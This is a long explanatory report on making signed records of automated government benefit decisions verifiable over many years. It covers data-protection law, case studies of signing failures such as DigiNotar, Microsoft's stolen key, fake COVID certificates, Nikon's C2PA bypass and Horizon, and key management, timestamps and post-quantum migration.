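A narrower change, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, is already law. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many companies that use programs to make or help make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests must state in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information the programs use. Because the amendment doesn't require a record of each decision, someone who reads in a policy that software calculates housing benefit still couldn't learn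 from it which version of the rules produced her figure of 546.

Australian law allowed computers to make social security decisions long before Robodebt. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 treats a decision by a computer program as a decision by the head of the department. This assigns formal responsibility, much as Spain's published resolutions do, but it does not help anyone find out what the program did.

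### Erasing a fact from a permanent record

A log that exposes every deletion is a problem for an authority with a legal duty to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions for legal obligations, public tasks and legal claims. The housing authority could therefore refuse to delete the claimant's income while she can still appeal, but it could not keep the figure forever just because its log exposes deletions.

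The usual approach is to put only salted digests in the permanent log and keep the facts and salts in an ordinary database, where the authority can delete them. *Mandato* does something similar with sensitive values, partly to reduce the personal data in its log.

Lawyers can disagree about whether the remaining digest is still personal data. While the authority has the salt, the digest is clearly personal data for the authority, which can link it to the claimant. Once the authority has destroyed every copy of the salt, nobody can test a guess against the digest, and there is a good argument that it no longer relates to an identifiable person. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority, CNIL, accepted that destroying the secret brings a result close to erasure, but it did not call the two identical.

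The EU's Court of Justice somewhat strengthened the argument in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. It held that data stripped of direct identifiers can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has means of identifying the person that it could reasonably be expected to use. An outside witness that has only the root of a Merkle tree with thousands of packages probably has no such means.

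The authority is in a weaker position. Salts can survive in backups or in the file of an old appeal. A digest may also sit beside a case number and an exact time, which could identify the claimant without any hashing. A visible outcome of 546 still lets the landlord calculate the claimant's income. The argument for keeping a bare digest seems strong, but a package that still shows the case number and the amount is almost certainly personal data, so the authority would have to move those fields into the deletable part as well.

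### Correcting a fact under a valid signature

Suppose the claimant proves in 2031 that her income was 1,240. The GDPR gives her a right to have the inaccurate figure corrected, but if the authority changes it in the old package, the signature becomes invalid and the evidence of the mistake is lost.

The Court of Justice's 2017 ruling in *Nowak*, about a candidate's exam script, suggests a solution. The court held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose of collecting it. A wrong answer in an exam accurately records what the candidate knew, so he can't demand to correct it afterwards. By the same reasoning, the old package accurately records that the authority used 1,420 on 14 March 2026. But the figure is wrong as a statement of the claimant's income, and any system that still uses it that way has to change.

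The authority can meet both needs by issuing a second package with an income of 1,240, an award of 582, the reason for the change and the digest of the first package. It should also restrict access to the first package to appeals and audits, so that clerks don't reuse the incorrect income of 1,420. The GDPR requires the authority to tell anyone who received the wrong figure about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This doesn't include witnesses that hold only digests, because they never received the figure.

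Deleting facts on time causes a problem if someone later finds that the rules were unlawful, as some of the older Carer's Allowance cases show. An authority that had kept only digests would know that it had made a decision but could not calculate the refund.

The authority could reduce this risk by giving each claimant a full copy of her package, including the salts, on the day of the decision. Her copy would still match the digest in the log years after the authority had deleted its own, and she could use it to claim a refund. She could still open the digest, but the income information is her own, and she decides who sees it.

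## Reported failures: valid signatures on false or unauthorised records

Investigators, a judge and the organisations involved have described several failures in which records passed technical checks but were false or unauthorised. Usually, the wrong people could use the key, the wrong input reached the signing program, or someone had deleted records or never made them.

### An intruder inside a certificate authority

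The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued certificates that Dutch government services relied on. Some of them supported electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of the security company Fox-IT's investigation into a break-in at DigiNotar.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key. An operator had to insert a smartcard to activate each key, but some servers signed lists of revoked certificates automatically, so their keys must have been active. While a key was active, the module would sign whatever a compromised server sent it, so the intruder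 didn't need to steal the key.

Investigators identified 531 false certificates. An attacker used one of them, for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when it resumed on 19 July it found a mismatch. Staff revoked the false certificates they could find and believed by the end of July that they had contained the incident, but they had missed the Google certificate. Its serial number was only in a deleted database file, which investigators later recovered. On 28 August a Gmail user reported a warning from his Chrome browser, which made an extra check on Google's certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not reporting the attack to customers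 or the authorities immediately.

The logs could not show how much the intruder had done, because DigiNotar generally stored them on servers that the intruder controlled. On the server for government certificates, logging stopped for about eight hours on 2 July. The logs also recorded the names on certificates but not the serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke the certificates. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, investigators found a log entry but no certificate. DigiNotar eventually changed its status service to accept only certificates that it knew to be genuine.

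Even that could not fully restore trust, because the intruder may have been able to issue a certificate with the same name, serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different key. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

A reviewer could still have had some confidence in one of the eight servers, the one that issued certificates for card payments. According to DigiNotar, that server's smartcard had stayed in a vault throughout the break-in, and the server's logs showed no activity. DigiNotar had no record of where the other smartcards were during that time. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that an offline record of when staff inserted and removed them could have shown that other keys had not been misused.

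### A signing key from 2016

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes an attack that used a stolen signing key. Microsoft's email service accepts signed tokens as proof that a user has logged in. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China forged tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

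Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type after replacing them manually led to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff about old keys. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft listed its consumer and business keys at one address but had not properly updated its software to tell them apart, so the consumer key gave access to government mailboxes. A reviewer avoids this mistake if her list ties each key to one kind of determination.

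The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June through a rule it had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have passed for normal, but staff investigated and called Microsoft the next day.

Microsoft could identify the forged tokens because its login system had not issued them. After Microsoft withdrew the key, its systems no longer signed with it, so any new signature had to come from the intruders. If the intruders had taken a key in daily use, Microsoft would have had to separate their tokens from millions of its own.

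Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft but did not know how or when it had happened. In September 2023 it named a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before mid-May.

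Microsoft had not collected detailed logs for victims without the more expensive licence, so they could not reconstruct what the intruders had read. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed the department's data on 21 June, but logs later showed access on 6 June. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

### COVID certificates for invented people

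In October 2021 people found a valid EU COVID certificate online for "Adolf Hitler", born on 1 January 1900. Official apps in Italy and Germany accepted it. Certificates for Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob SquarePants also circulated. Early news reports blamed a stolen signing key, according to Threatpost (2021).

The available evidence points to misuse of the issuing systems rather than compromised keys. In a statement that Threatpost quotes, the European Commission said that the keys were safe and that the culprits either had valid credentials for national IT systems or were misusing such credentials. Five months later, after the Commission had checked with member states, its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) still found no reason to think that anyone had compromised a key, and attributed the fraud mostly to individual staff of authorised issuers.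 The Commission was defending its own system, but The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reports that experts also suspected an access problem, in this case unprotected web portals in North Macedonia.

In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government (2021) reported that regional health services had suspended several employees. The employees were suspected of entering false vaccination records on request, from which the system then produced valid certificates.

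Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*, written before the cause was known, explains why it matters whether a key was stolen or access was abused. If someone has misused the issuing system, its operator can fix the weakness, compare the certificates issued with the vaccination records, and revoke those that don't match. If the operator knows only when the misuse happened, it can reject all certificates from that period.

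A thief with the key can make certificates on his own computer, with any date and without leaving a record. The issuer then has to withdraw the key, which invalidates every genuine certificate signed with it. Publishing a list of all genuine certificates would avoid this, but the list would take up 640 megabytes for a country of 40 million people, with one 16-byte digest each.

Checking vaccination records would not have exposed the suspected Dutch fraud, because the employees were suspected of falsifying those records too. An investigator would need other evidence, such as whether the person attended an appointment.

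Other countries' apps could keep accepting a false certificate even after one country had identified it. Member states agreed to block two such certificates in October 2021, but the EU did not adopt a shared revocation mechanism until March 2022, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*. People also shared genuine certificates on Telegram for others to use. The Dutch health ministry said it could not legally block a code that belonged to a real person, according to NL Times' *Large-scale Covid access pass fraud found on Telegram*.

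### A camera that signed another camera's picture

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6III camera that included a service meant to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). The camera signed each photograph under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from.

Within about a week, a user named Adam Horshack had got round it, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes:

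1. He took a memory card from another camera, with an image on it that the Z6III had not captured.
2. He put the card into the Z6III and switched on its multiple-exposure mode, which combines two pictures.
3. He chose the image on the card as the first exposure.
4. He took the second with the lens cap on, which added only a black frame.

The Z6III signed the combined picture, which then passed an official online verification tool. Horshack's test image read "Hacked by Horshack!", but the same method would have worked with a manipulated news photograph. The signing function accepted the multiple-exposure mode's output without checking where the first picture had come from, so he didn't need to steal a key or break into anything.

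Nikon suspended the service on 5 September without naming the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month it announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Fixing the camera would have protected only future photographs. Without revocation, pictures made with the trick would have continued to pass verification, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* (2025).

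The revocation also affected honest photographers. A valid signature still showed that a Z6III had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the scene had been in front of the lens. To prove that, a photographer would need other evidence, such as neighbouring shots or a witness.

Storing the key in better hardware would not have helped, because the camera was signing with the right key throughout.

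### Horizon's audit data

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled on whether the Post Office's Horizon accounting system was reliable. The court found that bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts and had done so many times. It called the original version, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust" and found the later versions better.

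Horizon sent a copy of each branch's transactions to a central audit store run by Fujitsu. The transactions had consecutive numbers, and the stored files had digital seals. When Fujitsu extracted data for a dispute, it could check for missing numbers, duplicates and changed files. These checks could show that the store still held what it had received, but not that Horizon had recorded a transaction correctly.

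A bug discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington, a Scottish Post Office branch, shows that an unaltered record can be false. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) covers it along with the other known bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The subpostmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The recorded total of £32,000 left the branch apparently £24,000 short. An auditor would have found four properly numbered, unaltered entries, and would have had to know that only one bundle of cash existed to find the mistake.

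The records could also mislead readers about who had taken an action. At a branch in Lepton, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment after a connection failed. The standard extract from the audit store did not make clear that the reversal was automatic, so it looked as though the subpostmaster had made it.

Remote access made the problem worse. The court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. In the original version of Horizon, they could make an inserted transaction appear to come from the branch's own counter. The audit store would then have kept it as accurately as a real one. Until July 2015, the log of one powerful type of access recorded when staff logged on and off but not what they did.

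Subpostmasters could not search the audit store. They had to rely on the Post Office to request the data from Fujitsu, and the Post Office often used other reports to investigate shortfalls. Much of the evidence that persuaded the court came from outside the audit store, including Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. For the housing claim, this suggests that the reviewer should also ask for the fault reports on housing-benefit 7.1.

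### Comparing the failures

| Case | Key stolen | Access abused | Content false | Record incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Not needed; the intruder used keys inside the hardware | Yes, by an outsider | Yes, certificates for websites whose owners had not requested them | Yes, deleted records and gaps in the logs |
| Microsoft | Yes, by unknown means | Not needed to sign the tokens | Yes, tokens for logins that never happened | Yes, short retention and no detailed logs for most victims |
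| COVID certificates | No, according to the Commission | Yes, through valid credentials | Yes, invented people and suspected false vaccinations | Not established |
| Nikon | No | No, an owner used an ordinary feature | Yes, an image from another camera | Yes, the source of the first exposure |
| Horizon | No key theft at issue | Staff could alter accounts remotely | Yes, through bugs | Yes, gaps in the log of remote access |

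Every row involves false content, but only Microsoft's case involved a stolen key. Better key protection could have stopped the Microsoft intruders and limited the damage at DigiNotar, but it would have made no difference to Nikon's camera or the bugs in Horizon.

People found these failures by comparing the signed or sealed records with something else, such as DigiNotar's office records, the State Department's log of mailbox access or the actual cash in a branch. Checking a signature did not by itself expose any of them. People recognised the false COVID certificates by their absurd names, and Horshack knew what his camera had photographed. These examples support Zhao's argument for a second record outside the operator's control, although the office records that helped in DigiNotar's case were its own.

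The remedies also invalidated different amounts of genuine material. Microsoft could revoke its old key with little disruption because the key should no longer have been in use. DigiNotar and Nikon had to withdraw genuine certificates along with false ones because they could not reliably separate the two. An authority that had signed five years of housing awards with one key would face the same problem on a larger scale if that key were stolen, unless it had outside timestamps or copies from before the theft.

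### How many failures nobody notices

These reports cannot show how common such failures are, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed. The State Department noticed its case through a log it had bought, which few, if any, other victims had. DigiNotar's test could have stayed broken for another month. The Dalmellington bug had occurred more than 100 times in the five years before Fujitsu investigated it.

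The COVID certificates show why false records with valid signatures are hard to detect. The Commission counted 1.72 billion certificates by March 2022 and described the number of reported frauds as small. The Connexion reports that sellers used names like Adolf Hitler to advertise that their forgeries worked. But a buyer would have asked for a certificate in their own name, and it would have looked normal at a border. If one in 100,000 certificates had been false, there would have been 17,200 false certificates.

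The sample is also biased towards large organisations and serious harm. A government board investigated Microsoft, a ministry took over the inquiry into DigiNotar, and the subpostmasters had to sue. A small housing authority that signed a few hundred false awards might never attract an investigation. None of these cases involved a signed benefit determination, so they show how such a system can fail but not how often.

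An authority could estimate how often its signed packages contain false facts by drawing packages at random and having an outside auditor check the facts with employers, landlords and claimants. If the auditor found no false facts in 1,000 packages, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To find determinations without a package, the auditor would need a separate sample of applications or payments.

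## Managing keys for as long as a decision can be challenged

The housing claimant appeals five years after her decision, and errors like the one in Carer's Allowance can go back a decade. By then the authority will have replaced its keys several times, and someone may have stolen one. The reviewer has to know which keys were trustworthy in March 2026, and needs evidence of this that is still valid at the time of the review.

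### Six keys

The full scheme needs at least six signing keys. If an official signs some cases personally, that official needs one too.

| Key | Where the holder keeps it | Who can trigger a signature | When to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule publisher | Hardware tokens in three departments, offline | Any two of the departments, a few times a year | Every one to three years |
| Approving body | A hardware module in the inspectorate's safe | Two inspectors together, once per certificate | Every three years or so, with an overlap |
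| Service | The memory of the running program | The program | Every few hours, automatically |
| Certifying agent | A hardware module connected to the benefit software | Only the approved release of that software | Every year, with the agent certificate |
| Timestamp authority | A hardware module at an outside company | Anyone who sends a digest | Every year or so |
| Witness | A small device that somebody else runs | A log whose new checkpoint extends the old one | Rarely, because every reviewer must then update her list |

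An authority that held all six keys could forge any record of its past decisions. In 2031 it could invent a rule set, certify an agent for 2026, sign a package for 646 and date everything 14 March 2026, and every check would pass. It can't backdate the package without the timestamp authority's key, approve its own update of 10 March without the inspectorate's key, or get a second version of its log accepted without the witness's key.

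The keys that stay inside the authority also need different holders. A programmer who could both change the benefit software and publish rules could put the same error in both, and a rerun would produce the same wrong payment. Separate keys don't help much if they are all in one cloud account under one administrator, because that administrator controls them all.

### Hardware, triggers and lifetimes

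As DigiNotar found, a hardware security module does not stop an intruder on a connected server from requesting signatures. For keys that sign only a few times a year, the best protection is to keep the module offline and require two people to switch it on.

The certifying agent's key can't work that way, because it signs all day. But the module can reject any program that does not match the agent certificate, and it can limit signatures per minute. If it also counts signatures, the authority can compare the count with its archive. If the count is 1,000,003 and the archive holds 1,000,000 packages, three signatures have no archived package. Test runs or a power cut might explain them, but so might forgery, and without the count the authority wouldn't know to investigate.

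The 2020 edition of *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests using a private signing key for one to three years. It generally advises against backing up such keys, with exceptions for cases like a certificate authority's key. Losing a signing key does little harm, because old packages can be checked with the public key alone and the authority can make a new key to sign later ones. A backup mainly creates a second copy that could be stolen.

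When the authority retires a signing key, it should destroy the private key and keep the public key for as long as anyone might appeal. It should publish each new public key before signing with the matching private key, or reviewers will reject genuine packages until they have it. It should also automate and rehearse the change so that staff don't put it off, as Microsoft's did.

Timestamp authorities commonly sign with a key for a year or so and then destroy it. The key's certificate typically lasts much longer, because people need to check the timestamp tokens for many years.

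### A key stolen in June and missed until September

Suppose the authority manages its keys carelessly. The benefit service and its certifying agent share one key, housing-agent-2026, stored in a file on the server. The authority is still using it in 2027, and the inspectorate has renewed the agent certificate under the same key. On 1 June 2027 a thief copies the file. The authority notices on 1 September and revokes the key that day.

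The theft doesn't invalidate the claimant's package from March 2026. Its timestamp token covers the signed package, including the signature, and is dated 10:07 on 14 March. So the signature existed more than 14 months before the theft, when only the authority had the key. The thief can't alter the package either, because its digest would no longer match the one in the token.

In July 2027 the thief makes a forgery for an accomplice and dates it 14 March 2026. He is careful and records a rent of 1,000 and an income of 1,270, for which rule set 2026.3 gives 646. The signature is valid, the date falls within the agent certificate, and rerunning the rules confirms the amount. He is left with three ways to deal with the timestamp, and none of them works:

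- He leaves it out, and the reviewer treats the package as undated.
- He requests a new one. The timestamp authority will happily supply it, but with a date in July 2027.
- He copies the claimant's token, whose digest belongs to her package.

After 1 September a reviewer can sort packages by the date of their tokens:

| Date of the token | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|
| Before 1 June 2027 | The signature is older than the theft, so she can rely on it |
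| 1 June to 1 September 2027 | Either the authority or the thief could have signed |
| After 1 September 2027 | She should reject it, because the authority had stopped using the key |
| No token | Either could have signed, whatever date the package gives |

The last row describes the most damaging case. A genuine package from March 2026 without a token is now indistinguishable from the thief's forgery, because both have a valid signature under a stolen key and a date that the signer chose. An agency that makes a million decisions a year would produce about 250,000 packages in the three months between theft and discovery. If none of its packages had an outside timestamp, all 1.7 million since January 2026 would be in doubt.

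Other outside evidence can support some of them. If a witness signed a checkpoint of the authority's log in April 2026, every package the checkpoint covers existed by then. The log also helps with the three doubtful months, because forgeries made by a thief who has only the key never enter it. If he also controls the log server, the reviewer has to rely on other records, such as the bank's payments or the post room's list of applications.

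Two of the three shortcuts would have been easy to avoid. If the authority had destroyed its 2026 key at the end of that year, the thief could have taken only the 2027 key. If someone outside the authority had also watched the destruction, nobody would need to doubt the 2026 packages. If the service and the agent had signed with separate keys, the thief would have needed both.

### Who decides when the theft happened

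The sorting works only if the date of the theft is right. Investigators often can't establish that date, and Microsoft never did. The safe choice is the last date someone can show the key was still secure. If the server's access records rule out a theft up to 15 April 2027 but are missing after that, a cautious reviewer would treat packages as doubtful from 15 April on, not from 1 June.

A revocation notice therefore needs to give both the date the authority withdrew the key and the date it thinks the key became unsafe. The standard format for lists of revoked certificates has an optional "invalidity date" field for the second.

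The authority also has an interest in this date. If it regretted an award from May 2026, it could claim that the theft happened in April 2026 and disown its signature. If it wanted to protect its reputation, it could date the theft later than it happened. The inspectorate should therefore issue the notice and attach the evidence for the earlier date. A tribunal should be slow to accept a theft that the authority discovers only after losing a case.

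### A rule that downgrades everything

Abak's format handles revocation much more bluntly. It has three levels of assurance. The lowest, Core, means only that the record has the right structure and its digests agree, which a forger can also achieve. The middle level adds a signature under a key the verifier accepts, and the highest adds an independent witness. If the verifier's list marks a key as revoked, no record signed with that key can rate above Core, whatever the record's stated date. This applies even to witnessed records, because the highest level requires the middle one.

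On 1 September 2027, the claimant's package and the thief's forgery would get the same grade. Abak's reason is that a date written by the producer can't restore trust in the producer's key, which is sound as far as it goes. He accepts that independent evidence of time could validate an old record, but leaves such evidence out of the definition of the levels.

The blunt rule is better for software that decides whether to act on a record now, since a false acceptance could cost money and a false rejection only causes a delay. In an appeal, the same rule would discard good evidence. A reviewer using this format should report the Core grade and, separately, what the timestamp shows. The authority also must not mark keys as revoked when it is only retiring them, or every routine replacement would downgrade a year of packages.

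Farley tells issuers to publish a start and end date with each key and says that verifiers should check them. If the verifier compares those dates only with the date in the receipt, someone who has stolen the key can pass the check by giving a forgery a date between them. The check becomes useful when the verifier compares the key's dates with a date from a source outside the receipt.

### Evidence that outlives certificates

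By 2031 the agent certificate from 2026 will have expired, and the inspectorate's website may have changed or gone. Lists of revoked certificates may no longer show that it was revoked, because an issuer can drop an entry once the certificate has expired. The authority therefore has to collect the supporting evidence while it is available and store it with the package.

ETSI, a European standards body, defines four levels for this in its signature formats:

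| Level | What it adds | What the reviewer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| B-B | The signature and its basic details | Check it while the certificate is valid |
| B-T | A trusted timestamp | Show that the signature is older than a revocation |
| B-LT | All certificates and revocation data | Check it after the issuers' websites have gone |
| B-LTA | A further timestamp over everything above, repeated as needed | Check it after the earlier algorithms have weakened |

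A revocation status list that the inspectorate issued on the morning of 14 March can't show a theft reported that afternoon, so the authority should wait for the next list and store that one.

ETSI's JSON version of these levels builds on JSON Web Signature, which none of the formats from Farley, Abak and Toraman uses. An authority using one of those formats could instead keep the evidence in a separate file. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an IETF standard, defines such a file. It works with any kind of data because it needs only the data's digest.

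Their method renews old evidence in two ways, which for the claimant's package might go like this:

```
T1 (2026) = token over SHA-256(signed package)
T2 (2029) = token over SHA-256(T1, with its certificates)
T3 (2045) = token over SHA3-256(package) and SHA3-256(T1, T2)
```

The authority gets T2 because the signature algorithm in T1 may soon weaken. T2 shows that T1 existed in 2029, when nobody could forge such a token, and T1 shows that the package existed in March 2026. Someone who breaks T1's algorithm in 2035 could make false tokens dated 2026, but T2 would not cover them.

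T3 deals with a weakening hash function. The authority has to read every package again and hash it with a new function, whereas T2 needed only the old tokens. At 10 kilobytes each, 20 million packages take up 200 gigabytes, which one disk can read in under an hour. Reading the scanned payslips would take days.

Renewal is cheap because one token can cover many others. An agency that timestamps one Merkle root an hour collects 43,800 tokens in five years. It can put them in a new tree and buy a single token for the root. Each old token then needs a proof of at most 16 digests.

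The authority must renew each token before its algorithm or key fails, because the new token is worthless if somebody could already forge the old one when the authority requested the renewal. A stolen timestamp key also makes forgery possible, without any warning. Adams and colleagues, who defined the timestamp protocol, accept that nobody can trust any token signed with a stolen key. One of their remedies is to get tokens from two timestamping authorities, so that a thief would need both keys. For hourly roots, this means 17,520 tokens a year instead of 8,760.

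### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out an Ed25519 private key from the public key. Nobody has built one that can do this. If somebody does, the effect on old packages would be like that of the theft of June 2027, except that it would affect every Ed25519 key at once.

In its 2024 draft transition plan, NIST pointed out that protecting logins is less urgent than protecting secret messages, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them later but gains nothing from breaking a login key after the login. A decision package is different because the reviewer checks it years afterwards. She can still rely on a 2026 signature if an unforgeable token shows that it predates quantum computers able to break it. Hash functions hold up much better against quantum computers. Farley estimates that reversing SHA-256 on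 one would take about 2^128 steps, which remains out of reach, so the digests, hash chains and Merkle trees can stay as they are.

The main replacement for Ed25519 is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in August 2024. It relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Regenscheid (2026), a NIST cryptographer, lists 2,420-byte signatures for the smallest version, ML-DSA-44. Farley recommends the next size up, ML-DSA-65, for new systems.

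| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| Signatures on a million packages | 64 megabytes | 2.4 gigabytes | 3.3 gigabytes |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 52 times as long as an Ed25519 one, but 3.3 gigabytes of signatures a year is very little compared with the storage the scanned payslips need. The longer signatures could cause problems in software that expects 128 hexadecimal characters instead of 6,618. Farley's draft forbids verifiers from rejecting a signature for its length alone.

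NIST has also standardised SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. Its signatures start at 7,856 bytes and take longer to make. The extra size and time hardly matter for the rule publisher and the inspectorate, which sign a few times a year and whose signatures have to last.

NIST published the final version of its plan for retiring older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). These algorithms become "deprecated" after 2030, meaning users may continue at their own risk, and "disallowed" for new signatures after 2035 (MeriTalk, *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*). They include EdDSA, the family that contains Ed25519 (The Vanguard USA, *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, 2026). The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030. The final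 version deprecates all key sizes (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets an earlier deadline for the most important US federal systems, which must use post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. All these dates may become earlier. On 3 December 2026 NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

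A reviewer can still check a 2026 signature in 2036. NIST's draft has a "legacy use" category, which lets people verify old signatures with an algorithm they may no longer use for new ones. But this permission does not make old signatures harder to forge, so the authority still needs the later timestamps.

The hardware is likely to take longest. NIST warns in its draft that makers will have to upgrade or redesign security modules for the larger keys. The US National Security Agency sets the rules for military and intelligence systems. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it tells the owners of those systems to prioritize hardware roots of trust, because these can be impossible to update after purchase. A chip that attests which program is running has such a root. If the housing authority buys a chip in 2027 that can sign only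 with an elliptic-curve key, the chip's reports may be worth little as evidence by 2035, whatever algorithm the packages use.

While migrating from Ed25519 to ML-DSA, the authority can sign each package with both. A forger then has to break both algorithms, but only if the reviewer's software requires both signatures. If it accepts either one alone, a forger who has broken one algorithm can leave out the other signature. The reviewer's list of keys should therefore state the date from which a package needs both. NIST's draft accepts dual signatures but warns that they add complexity and lead to a second migration later, when the older algorithm is dropped.

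### Weaknesses that AI systems find

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in faulty programs. The companies reported them to the US government, do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and have moved the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

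The statement does not specify which algorithms are affected, whether the weaknesses concern signatures, key exchange or something else, or how much easier they make an attack. The advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that older public-key methods are involved, but those include key exchange as well as signatures. The statement therefore does not show that anyone can now forge an Ed25519 signature, and it gives a tribunal no reason to doubt a package from March 2026. It also offers some indirect reassurance about SHA-256, because SLH-DSA, one of the unaffected standards, can use that hash function.

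On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes in the standard, the attack would take far more computing than the best earlier ones, which are also impractical. The work still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining schemes built on different mathematics. At its highest level, ML-DSA produces signatures of about 4.6 kilobytes.

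These results matter for packages mainly because they can arrive quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when an AI model found a better attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 of computing. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real signature was at risk.

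The usual plan for renewing timestamps relies on algorithms weakening gradually and in public, so that archives have years to react. That looks less safe now, and an attacker who found a weakness would not announce it. The authority should renew its timestamps on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two or three years, without waiting for a warning. It could also get two tokens each time, one under ML-DSA and one under SLH-DSA, once timestamp authorities offer them, so that a single discovery would be unlikely to break both. With the old tokens in one tree, each round requires two new tokens.

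### Whether a small agency can manage this

A housing authority with a dozen staff in its benefits office will not run hardware modules, key ceremonies and an archive that renews itself. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells certificate-management systems, likewise expects the move to post-quantum cryptography to be hardest for organisations without the money or staff, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Badly managed keys may be worse than none, because a court could give too much weight to a signature that anybody in the office could have made.

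Authorities could share a signing service, with a central body running the hardware and signing the digests they send. The White House order already directs US agencies to identify similar savings in the move to post-quantum cryptography, through shared purchasing, joint training and central technical support. A specialist team would probably also replace its keys on time and notice an intruder sooner.

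But the service becomes a very attractive target. If it signs for 300 authorities that each make 40,000 determinations a year, an intruder could forge decisions for all of them, and three months of undetected access would put 3 million packages in doubt. The service also receives only digests, so it can't be used to check whether an award is real. DigiNotar's modules had much the same limitation. And if the same ministry runs the service and defends the appeals, the claimant gains little.

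Several precautions reduce this danger. Each authority should have its own key, so that one revocation doesn't affect the other 299. The service can publish a running count of signatures, which each authority can compare with its own records. The two sides can also split a key so that neither can sign alone. A method called FROST does this for Ed25519, and the result looks like an ordinary signature to the reviewer. Equivalent methods for ML-DSA are less mature, so an authority may have to use two complete signatures instead, one from each side.

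The other answer is to stop keeping signing keys. In Sigstore's system, a program proves its identity and gets a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The program signs, a public log records the signature, and the program discards the key. Years later the reviewer checks that the log entry falls within those ten minutes. A small authority would have no long-lived signing key to protect or replace.

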